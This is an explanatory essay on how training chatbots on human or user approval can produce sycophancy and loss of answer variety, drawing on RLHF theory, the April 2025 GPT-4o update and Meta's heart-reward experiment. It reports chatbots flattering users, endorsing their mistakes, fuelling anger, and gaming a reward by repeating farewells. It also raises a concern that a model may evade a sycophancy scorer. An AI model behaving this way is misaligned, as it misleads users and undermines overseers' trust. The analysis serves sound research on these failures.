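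### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

A reward tilt has to come from somewhere in the preference data. Comparing two agreeing answers, or two corrections, says nothing about whether agreement beats correction, so the relevant comparisons are "mixed pairs" of one agreeing and one correcting answer. Shapira and colleagues summarise these in a single bias statistic:

B = average of ln( P / (1 − P) ) over mixed pairs

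P is the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and there is enough data, the reward tilt equals B.

B can be negative even when raters usually choose the agreeing answer, because B averages the logarithms of the odds, so one lopsided loss can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat any correction by 60:40, while the other 10% are so fawning that they lose 99:1. Raters then choose the agreeing answer in about 54% of mixed pairs. But B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, so agreeing answers have the lower average reward, and very weak pressure makes the chatbot slightly less sycophantic.

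Suppose instead that the exceptional answers are corrections. All agreeing answers are equally good, 90% of corrections lose to them by 60:40, and the other 10% explain the error so well that they win 99:1. Raters again choose agreement about 54% of the time, and B is again −0.09. But under more pressure, the two cases lead to very different chatbots. If the base model agrees half the time and k is 1, training raises sycophancy to about 57% in the case with fawning answers and lowers it to about 9% in the case with excellent corrections. Sycophancy rises in the first case because training discards the fawning answers and promotes the milder agreeing ones.

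How often users prefer agreement is therefore a poor guide to what training will do. The result also depends on how good the best agreeing and disagreeing answers are, and on whether the base model ever writes them. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that reward models and crowdworkers mostly rated a correction above flattery when the correction explained the error.

People's choices may not fit Bradley and Terry's formula, in which case B can be positive even when the tilt is negative. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is about 0.32 but the tilt is −0.07. They also prove that the tilt must be positive if B is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

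Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief. Users who vote on answers have nearly always written the prompt themselves, while paid raters often judge answers to other people's prompts. The conjecture was not tested, but if it is right, a company that replaced paid raters with users would get a more sycophantic reward model.

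### Picking the best of several answers

A company can optimise a chatbot's answers without changing the model's weights by sampling N answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, as Sharma and colleagues did. Shapira and colleagues show that this "best-of-N" selection multiplies an answer's probability by N · U^(N−1), where U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher. With 16 samples, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as likely, and a median answer is almost never chosen. Sycophancy rises if answers that agree with the user are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones.

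Picking the best of several samples depends only on how the answers rank, not on how strongly people prefer one to another. If a base model gives two answers equally often, picking the top-ranked of four samples returns the preferred one 94% of the time, whether people prefer it by 51:49 or by 90:10.

Best-of-N selection is also a way to test the theory with little compute. Shapira and colleagues used questions from an existing sycophancy test, in which a user either suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

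The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged the model's answer, and similar for reward models with 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The reward models thus scored the correction higher on most prompts, but a chatbot trained to maximise their scores would still learn to endorse a substantial minority of mistakes.

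The researchers next split the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-N selection to a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on those with a negative tilt. This is good evidence that the tilt predicts the direction of change, although the same reward model both measured the tilt and selected the answers. The test doesn't show where the tilt came from.

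The agreeing and correcting answers were written under different instructions, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth, so a reward model may have preferred an encouraging style rather than agreement itself. However, the split also predicted what happened to answers written without those instructions, so the tilt is unlikely to be only a result of how the staged answers were written.

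Shapira and colleagues also compared a Llama 3 model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterwards. This fits the claim that preference training can increase sycophancy, but it doesn't follow from the 30–40% figure. If the reward favours correction on most prompts, sycophancy can rise overall only if the model's answers shift more on the remaining prompts, or if the reward used in training differed from the ones they measured.

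The theory assumes unlimited preference data, a reward model that can fit any pattern in that data, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models learn from a finite number of votes, and strong optimization pressure moves the chatbot's answers furthest from the ones people rated. The predictions are therefore least reliable under strong pressure, which is when a slight preference is predicted to become dominant. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel its rise, but they have not tested it in training.

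### Losing the other good answers

Sycophancy concerns questions on which the user is wrong. When a question has several good answers, the same reweighting can cause narrowing, a loss of variety in the model's answers that researchers often call mode collapse. Someone who asks for a drink recommendation might always hear "coffee", although nearly half of all people prefer tea.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form preference collapse, where the model practically ignores what a minority prefers. Without the penalty for departing from the base model, even a 51:49 preference would lead to this. The penalty prevents collapse, but the chatbot's answers generally reflect people's preferences only if k is 1 and the base model gives all the answers equally often.

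A lopsided base model produces a lopsided result. In the table, at k = 1, a base model that gives an answer 10% of the time ends up giving it only 14% of the time, even though people prefer that answer by 60:40. An answer the base model never gives stays at zero, however popular it is. Preference training can therefore entrench the base model's tendencies as well as people's tastes. Xiao and colleagues stress that even a perfect reward model would not solve this, because the distortion comes from the training objective.

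They looked for this lopsidedness in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For random pairs of answers to the same prompt, the base model usually gave nearly all the probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that length explains part of this. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer, and texts of different lengths can have very unequal probabilities. The result is therefore less alarming than it looks, because a model can express a minority view in thousands of wordings, and the view need not be rare even if each wording is improbable.

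Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety, so that the optimal chatbot gives each answer in proportion to e^r. Without limits, the bonus made the smaller model write gibberish, because it rewards spreading probability over all possible strings of words, most of which are meaningless. After they limited the bonus to answers that were plausible under the base model, the gap between the chatbots' preferences and the reward model's was 29% smaller for Llama and 41% smaller for OPT than after standard RLHF.

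Whether a chatbot should give answers in the same proportions as people prefer them depends on the question. If 60% of raters choose the correct explanation of a wing's lift, a chatbot that matched them would give the wrong one 40% of the time. Turning 60:40 into 98:2 is therefore an improvement for factual questions, as long as the majority is right. It is a loss when the question is about drinks, story ideas or political opinions, because the minority isn't making a mistake.

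### A taste for the familiar

Raters' preferences can also narrow the range of a model's answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that a major cause of this narrowing is "typicality bias", a tendency to prefer familiar text that cognitive psychologists have documented in other settings. They found the bias in preference datasets. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) summarise this evidence in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, writing that annotators tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when choosing between answers matched for correctness.

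This kind of bias narrows the range of answers especially strongly because it rewards what is already common. Suppose the reward for an answer includes a term α · ln π_base(y|x), so that more probable answers score higher. In the solution of the RLHF objective, this term raises the base probability to the power 1 + kα. If α is 0.5, raters have only a mild preference: about 59% of the time, they choose an answer over an equally good one that is half as probable. But with k = 10 the exponent is 6. If the base model gives three equally good answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, training changes them to about 95%, 4% and 0.4%.

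In this example, nobody thinks the most common answer is better in substance. As with flattery, a more accurate reward model would only learn the preference for that answer more precisely.

The lost variety may still be recoverable. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several answers, with a probability for each, instead of just one. According to Liu, their measure of diversity fell from 20.8% to 10.8% after direct preference optimisation, and this prompt recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity without retraining. Training apparently made the less common answers unlikely by default but didn't erase them. Most people don't prompt this way, so they would still get the most common answer.

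### How often do ten answers mean the same thing?

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites a figure from Liu: after alignment (the training that makes a model helpful and safe), 40 to 79% of questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark yield answers that form a single cluster of meaning. This figure is easy to misread as a range across models.

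Liu had one model, Qwen3-14B, answer each of 790 questions ten times, then put sufficiently similar answers in the same group. All ten answers fell into one group on 40% of questions when Liu measured similarity by comparing the pairs of letters in the answers, and on 79% when Liu used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

The exact rates depend heavily on the limit on answer length and on how answers are grouped. The main experiment cut answers off at 40 tokens, or roughly 27 words. On 50 questions, allowing 200 tokens reduced the rate from 32% to 8% by the letter-pair measure. A method that grouped answers only if each logically implied the other found a single group on 6–9% of 200 questions, compared with 28.5% for letter pairs. Liu merges answers whose similarity reaches a threshold, so a higher threshold should leave fewer questions with a single group,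 but the reported rates rise from 28% at a threshold of 0.3 to 55% at 0.5. This suggests an error in either the description or the figures.

The comparison with the base model is more convincing, because Liu measured both versions in the same way. On the 200 questions, the base version of Qwen3-14B's ten answers per question fell into 9.3 groups on average, and all ten matched on only 1% of questions. The trained version averaged 3.6 groups. Other families changed much less. After training, the answers all fell into one group on 5.5% of questions for a small Llama model, 4% for Zephyr, 1% for a Mistral model and 0.5% for Tulu 3. Zephyr and Tulu 3 were the two trained with k = 10, so pressure that was strong in theory did not produce a dominant answer to most questions by this measure.

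TruthfulQA is also a poor test of narrowing, because its questions are about popular misconceptions and most have one right answer. When Liu asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, all ten answers were that they pass harmlessly through the body, which is what a good chatbot should say every time. When the question was what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, the answers were split between a famous misquotation and the historical version. Always giving the historical version would have been less varied but better.

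On factual questions, a model can become just as consistent about a wrong answer. Researchers often check for errors by asking a model the same question several times and treating disagreement as a warning. This check can't distinguish right from wrong when all the answers agree. Liu found that the model's uncertainty about individual words still helped a little, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A user who asks again and gets the same answer therefore learns very little about whether it is true.

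### Different chatbots, similar answers

Questions with many good answers are a fairer test. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each model they tested 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as a request for a motto, and collected 50 answers to each. They used embeddings to measure the answers' similarity, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8.

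Answers from different models also resembled each other, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced identical mottos for a page about success and wealth. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers appeared to form two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

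These similarities are less striking when set against a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues found a similarity of only 0.1–0.2 between random answers to different requests, though they describe this as a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. They compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70–0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in the original study, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. So the models do converge, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

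Schaeffer and colleagues also rejected the claim that the metaphors form two clusters. They had a language model label the comparison in each metaphor. In 2,150 answers from the original study's models, 90% compared time to a river and 3% to weaving. In a newer set of 15 models, the shares were 81% and 14%. Exponential reweighting would produce this pattern of one dominant answer and a long tail of rare ones. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither team measured how often people would make that comparison now. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the supposedly human answers.

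As with typicality bias, prompting could recover some of the variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever most language models would say, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not change significantly.

None of this shows that preference training is the cause. Jiang and colleagues say the reasons remain unclear, and suggest that companies may share data sources or train on text generated by other models. They also compared reward models with 31,250 human judgments, collected from 25 people per example. The reward models matched people's ratings less well when individuals disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. A single score can't record such disagreement, so it provides no training signal for keeping both answers.

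### Other causes of narrowing

Before preference training, developers usually put a model through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, and this stage can also reduce variety. Liu measured variety in Zephyr, whose developers released the model at each step, and concluded that preference training mainly causes the loss while supervised fine-tuning largely preserves diversity. The evidence for this is thin. During preference training, the number of questions with a single group of answers rose from three to eight out of 200 (1.5% to 4%). The average number of groups fell by about the same amount in each stage, from 9.3 to 8.6 in supervised fine-tuning and then to 8.0 in preference training.

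Tulu 3's average, by contrast, fell from 9.5 to 9.0 during supervised fine-tuning, then recovered to 9.3 after a stage that combined preference training with rewards for checkable answers. Skobelev and colleagues report in their survey of earlier work that the stage with the greatest loss varies between model families. They also cite a study in which RLHF reduced the variety of summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. Preference training therefore doesn't always narrow a model's answers, and when they do narrow, it isn't always the main cause.

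Sometimes a dominant answer comes from particular training documents. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write stories and found that the characters' names clustered around a few, such as Elara and Elias. They cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one such pattern, stories about Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's later training data. Such a pattern can arise without any reader voting for the name. It can also be hard to remove by banning particular names, since the models concentrated on new names when Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned the most common ones.

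Narrowing may also result from too little data. Skobelev and colleagues measured the chance that two of a model's answers to the same prompt match, or how similar they are on average, and divided the result by the same figure for people. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models tested started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on people's responses, all four came close to 1. On programming problems, the models started with ratios between 0.74 and 1.64, so some were more varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from both above and below.

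This shows that imitating varied human answers can reverse narrowing, and that narrowing isn't inherent in language models. It leaves open what originally made those models narrow, because their developers had already trained them.

Skobelev and colleagues distinguish this sampling error from the effect of preference training. With more examples, a model that imitates people gets closer to the real variety of their answers, while a model that maximises reward gets closer to the reweighted probabilities. If k = 10 and two answers start out equally likely, a 60:40 preference leads the model to a 98:2 split however many people vote.

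## What happened when chatbots were trained on real users' ratings?

OpenAI and Meta have both reported what happened when they rewarded a chatbot for users' approval, OpenAI after a release that went wrong and Meta from an experiment that varied the weight given to that approval. Researchers have had better results with users' complaints and corrections, but they have not tested those methods for sycophancy.

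### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI often tests many small changes to ChatGPT's training separately and then combines them in one model. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, changes to memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT became more flattering. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

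The tests before release had mostly looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe them more fully in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and A/B tested the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that, in these tests, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

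The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But the newspaper, citing three employees, reports that the team had set up a chat channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, even though its written rules for the model discouraged it. OpenAI released HH because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

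ChatGPT's most vocal users complained about HH as soon as it was public. This doesn't necessarily contradict the A/B tests. People who post complaints online are not a random sample of users, and a compliment that seems pleasant once can become irritating by the twentieth time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which supports the second explanation. But OpenAI has not published ratings from the days when everyone had HH, so most users may still have liked it.

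### How much did the votes contribute?

The update added a reward based on votes, and the resulting model was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI was less certain about why. In an early assessment, it wrote that each of the changes combined in the update may have contributed. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

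Adding a reward based on user votes could make flattering answers more likely, even if the primary reward still scores them lower than frank ones. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the primary reward and 0.4 higher on the vote-based reward. With the training pressure k at 10, training on the primary reward alone cuts the odds of the flattering answer to about a twentieth of what they were. If the company adds the votes at equal weight, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher overall, and training multiplies its original odds by about 2.7.

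Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside OpenAI examined what went into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This may well be right, but OpenAI has not published a comparison of HH with an otherwise identical model trained without the users' votes, which would settle the question. It also has not disclosed how much weight the votes had.

Evidence also suggests that votes were not the only cause. In March, before HH existed, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders were receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. GG, the version that OpenAI restored, dated from late March, and Altman counted it among the updates that had made the chatbot too sycophantic. If the vote-based reward first appeared in HH, something else must have made GG sycophantic.

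That condition may not hold, because the first statement described thumbs votes as a normal part of how OpenAI shapes its models. Earlier versions may therefore have learned from votes in some other way. Selection in A/B tests could also have made them more agreeable.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

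In its first statement, the company had said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Whether this helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. If it counts how often people return, the measure would have favoured HH, which did well on that. Frequent use is also a doubtful sign of benefit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month, those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

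The clearest change came with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy, using conversations that resembled real ones, and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, where a lower score means less sycophancy, GPT-4o had scored 0.145. The standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons at length before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, a random sample of the standard model's answers showed sycophancy 69% less often than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% less often among paying users.

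These figures compare GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn, so they suggest that plenty of sycophancy remained after the rollback. They also come from the company that trained the model, and OpenAI doesn't explain how much the score used in training differed from the one used in testing. If the two were similar, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the sycophancy that the scorer detects while still pleasing users in ways it misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, raises this concern, though it also calls the move from blatant to subtler sycophancy a large improvement in the short term.

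OpenAI kept learning from users' preferences. GPT-5 came with a router that chooses which model should answer each question. OpenAI trains the router continually on signals that include measured correctness, how often users prefer each response, and when they switch models. Users' preferences can therefore affect which model replies without changing that model's weights.

OpenAI's later tests have focused on emotional harm. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an October 2025 update, introduced tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026, again reports on emotional reliance but lists no separate sycophancy test, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the improvement in GPT-5 has lasted.

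The 2026 card also shows that OpenAI still gives weight to online tests when they conflict with other evidence. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable answers fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the new defaults. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because it had seen no increase in undesirable answers during online experiments. This is better evidence than OpenAI had for HH, because the company checked for the harmful behaviour itself, not only whether users were pleased.

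User feedback can also help without serving as a training reward. OpenAI now tests new models on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and a separate model with web access checks each new answer. The flags are used only to find difficult questions. On this set and two others, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than an earlier default model.

### Rewarding hearts at Meta

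Meta has published an experiment that OpenAI's account lacks, comparing several models that differ only in how much users' approval counted in training. Users of its chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold an answer to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then used it to train a chatbot.

The researchers chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to continued use. Among new users, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of answers that received a heart on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up votes. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

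Only about one answer in 1,000 received a heart, so the researchers built a training set of a million examples in which one in ten had a heart. Given one answer with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the answer with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Its average score also predicted the change in hearts when real users tried a version of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions.

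The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The training rewarded all three for helpfulness (with a weight of 0.7) and safety (0.3). Hearts had a weight of 0 in one version, 0.1 in another and 0.3 in the third. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts from its users.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
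|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase, from about 1,000 hearts per million answers to 1,280, is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval roughly 19% to 37%). The interval for the smaller increase is about 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

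The reported loss of helpfulness was 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model was trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which only differences between scores are meaningful. The difference in scores is more informative. It was 0.25 at the higher weight, and the formula predicts that annotators would choose the less helpful of two answers with that gap about 44% of the time. At the lower weight, the difference was 0.07 and the figure is about 48%. The loss was therefore small at the lower weight, but it grew faster than the gain in hearts as the weight increased.

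The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The length of answers hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The version with the highest weight also learned to say goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it answered with one farewell after another. In the training data, people often added a heart as they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. After training, messages with "bye" were about four times as common as in the version without the reward. Training had amplified a modest preference in the ratings, though users had added the hearts because they liked the conversation rather than the goodbye itself.

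Han and colleagues found no visible exploitation of the reward at the lower weight, since that version didn't repeat its farewells. But it told someone who had just greeted it that it had been nice chatting. Compared with the version trained without hearts, it also said "bye" nearly three times as often, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Not being asked what happened may matter more than an extra goodbye to someone who has just described a bad day.

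The other rewards may have failed to prevent this because each was paired with its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model did not necessarily score the answers the heart model rewarded. The researchers suggest counting the heart reward only when an answer is also helpful enough, which would allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not at the start. They have not reported testing this.

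The experiment did not measure sycophancy or answer accuracy. Accuracy is a concern because the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and its developers considered it suitable only for improving tone and style. It also gave low scores to justified refusals. Filtering the data barely reduced this bias, so the developers relied on the safety reward to compensate. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, largely removed a similar bias by correcting 572 labels.

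### Learning from complaints

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used complaints rather than hearts, taking them from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of users' messages in WildChat repeated a request with a correction or clarification. After the fifth message in a conversation, the share was 83%.

Jin and colleagues had a small Llama model write an answer at each such point and then rewrite it using what the user said next. They used direct preference optimisation to make the rewrite more likely than the original. They also gave the model a summary of each user's tastes, drawn from their earlier conversations.

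The researchers had OpenAI's o3 model judge, on behalf of 100 WildChat users, whether each new answer was better than ChatGPT's original. The untrained Llama model won 32.5% of these comparisons, and the trained one won 52.0%. When the researchers instead trained the model on answers it had rewritten without seeing the users' complaints, it won 46.3%. The complaints therefore account for about six of the 20 points gained.

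Ten people also compared answers from the trained and untrained models and preferred the trained model's 72.6% of the time. This supports o3's evaluation, but the study had no human comparison with the model trained on rewrites made without complaints.

Users' complaints were of little use without filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. Training with this filtering raised the win rate by 23.4 points, compared with only 2.5 points without it. So a conventional reward model, with whatever biases it had, screened what the chatbot learned from users.

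In a second experiment, on reasoning, the researchers took 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems and simulated users who pointed to the faulty step without correcting it. Training on solutions rewritten using this feedback raised average accuracy on four maths and science benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. So a model can learn a lot from being told where it went wrong. But the simulated users knew where the errors were, because people had already marked each step as right or wrong. Real users often don't know where the error is, and may complain about a correct step.

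Peng and colleagues also used WildReward, their reward model built from reactions in conversations, to train a chatbot. A small Llama model wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and training favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. The Llama model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 with WildReward, and to 60.4 with a conventional reward model called ArmoRM.

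The largest gains, of about eight points, were on two benchmarks where a language model judges which answer is better. Accuracy on school maths problems rose from 83.6% to 87.9%. On a broad test of knowledge it rose by only 0.9 points, less than with ArmoRM. So rewarding users' predicted reactions made answers more appealing without making them less accurate on these tests.

Neither study tested whether the trained model agreed with users' mistakes, and higher scores from a language model can't rule that out. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language model judges chose flattering answers much more often than people did. Jin and colleagues' test is especially limited here because they asked the judge to simulate the user's own rating. A user who believes a myth might rate a correction poorly, and a judge that simulated that user accurately would give the same low rating.

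Different feedback signals can also push a chatbot in opposite directions. Hearts at Meta rewarded messages that ended a conversation, while Peng and colleagues counted a relevant follow-up question as a mild sign of satisfaction, which could reward answers that keep a conversation going. Hearts also made the chatbot more bubbly, whereas Jin and colleagues inferred from the histories of 5,000 WildChat users that 84.5% preferred a serious, formal tone and only 4.9% a casual one. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the people and products differed and a language model inferred the WildChat preferences, but they show that it is risky to treat any one signal as what users want.

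### Learning from the code developers keep

Developers often edit a code-completion tool's suggestions until they do what the developers need. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent Cloud that learns from the final result. When the tool suggests code, the system records the text before and after the cursor. Once the developer has moved elsewhere, it saves whatever is now between those two pieces of text, whether the developer accepted, changed or ignored the suggestion.

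A language model then shortens the saved code to the part that would have been useful at that moment, and another check removes invalid or unsafe examples. Finally, the researchers train the completion model to imitate the remaining examples, and no step in the process rewards approval.

With 50,000 such examples, the share of suggestions that Tencent Cloud's developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months, and the share that outside users accepted rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. The share of all code that came from the tool also rose, from 36.1% to 40.6% among outside users, which suggests that the model wasn't raising its acceptance rate just by making only the easiest suggestions. The comparison among Tencent Cloud's developers is weaker evidence than Meta's because it follows one group over time while the team kept improving the system.

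Developers are responsible for code that has to run, so they have a reason to fix bad suggestions. The code they keep is therefore a better guide to quality than a heart reaction, but not a guarantee. Dong and colleagues warn that this code may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick hack, and a model that learns from it would suggest the same hack to others. They measured whether developers accepted code, not whether it was correct. Sycophancy in the usual sense hardly arises in code completion, because the user isn't stating an opinion, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots that give advice.

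### What separated the failures from the successes

| Case | What users provided | Weight | What limited its influence | What the developers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, OpenAI | Thumbs votes | Undisclosed | Other rewards, including a weakened primary one | General ability, safety, votes and use, but not sycophancy |
| Meta AI, Han and colleagues | Hearts | 0.1 or 0.3 | Helpfulness and safety rewards | Hearts, tone, helpfulness and safety |
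| WildChat rewrites, Jin and colleagues | Requests for changes | Main source of training pairs | Filtering by a reward model | Simulated users' ratings, a small human study and reasoning |
| WildReward, Peng and colleagues | Reactions in later messages | Sole reward | Corrected labels | Accuracy and general quality |
| Echo, Dong and colleagues | Code left in place | Sole training target | Shortening and filtering | Acceptance and share of code written |

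The weight given to users' reactions doesn't by itself explain the results. Those reactions had only a modest weight in Meta's experiment, where the side effects were plain, but were the sole reward in the training with WildReward, where accuracy rose. The more successful methods used signals that often identified a fault, and cleaned them before training. But those methods were used on small research models or on code, where sycophancy was less likely to appear or nobody looked for it. OpenAI's HH update would also have looked like a success if the company had published only its benchmark scores and A/B results.

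Meta's experiment is the strongest evidence among these cases that training on approval can make favoured behaviour more common, because the three versions had the same training apart from the weight on hearts. The GPT-4o update fits the same pattern, but OpenAI made several changes at once, so this case can't isolate the effect of votes.

The GPT-4o update is weaker evidence of whether such behaviour lasts. OpenAI got rid of HH within days because it still had an older version to restore. That replaced the model's weights without correcting them, so it doesn't show whether further training could easily have removed what HH had learned. GPT-5 is more relevant because OpenAI trained it directly against sycophancy and measured a large reduction, but it was also a new model.

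Milder sycophancy remained after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG rather than to an earlier version because GG had gains in maths, science and coding that the company didn't want to lose. An unwanted behaviour can therefore persist, even if it would be easy to train away, because the same model has improvements the company wants to keep.

Users' preferences continued to influence OpenAI after it had reduced sycophancy. Some people found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI later let customers choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid". In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can meet such a goal by making its chatbot more useful, but HH had also brought people back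 more often.

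## Do all users' ratings count equally?

The votes and hearts that OpenAI and Meta trained on came only from people who chose to give them. Most users rarely do, and those who do can differ from the rest in how they feel, what they talk about and how often they use the chatbot. A small group can therefore have a disproportionate influence on training. Experiments with simulated users suggest that training on feedback can make answers worse on only one topic or for only one kind of user, and ordinary tests are likely to miss this.

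### Who votes

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use at work. The 372 developers in the sample had about 6,300 conversations. They voted in about 2% of those conversations and rated 0.6% of individual replies. Hearts at Meta were even rarer, at about one answer in 1,000.

Votes were more common on the public website for BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta launched in 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31% of its users voted at least once and 19% of conversations contained a vote. These conversations averaged 23 messages, so users had many chances to vote. Asking people directly works better. *Sounding Board* (2018) describes a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa whose users were asked for a rating at the end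 of each conversation. They gave one in 43% of the conversations that lasted at least three turns.

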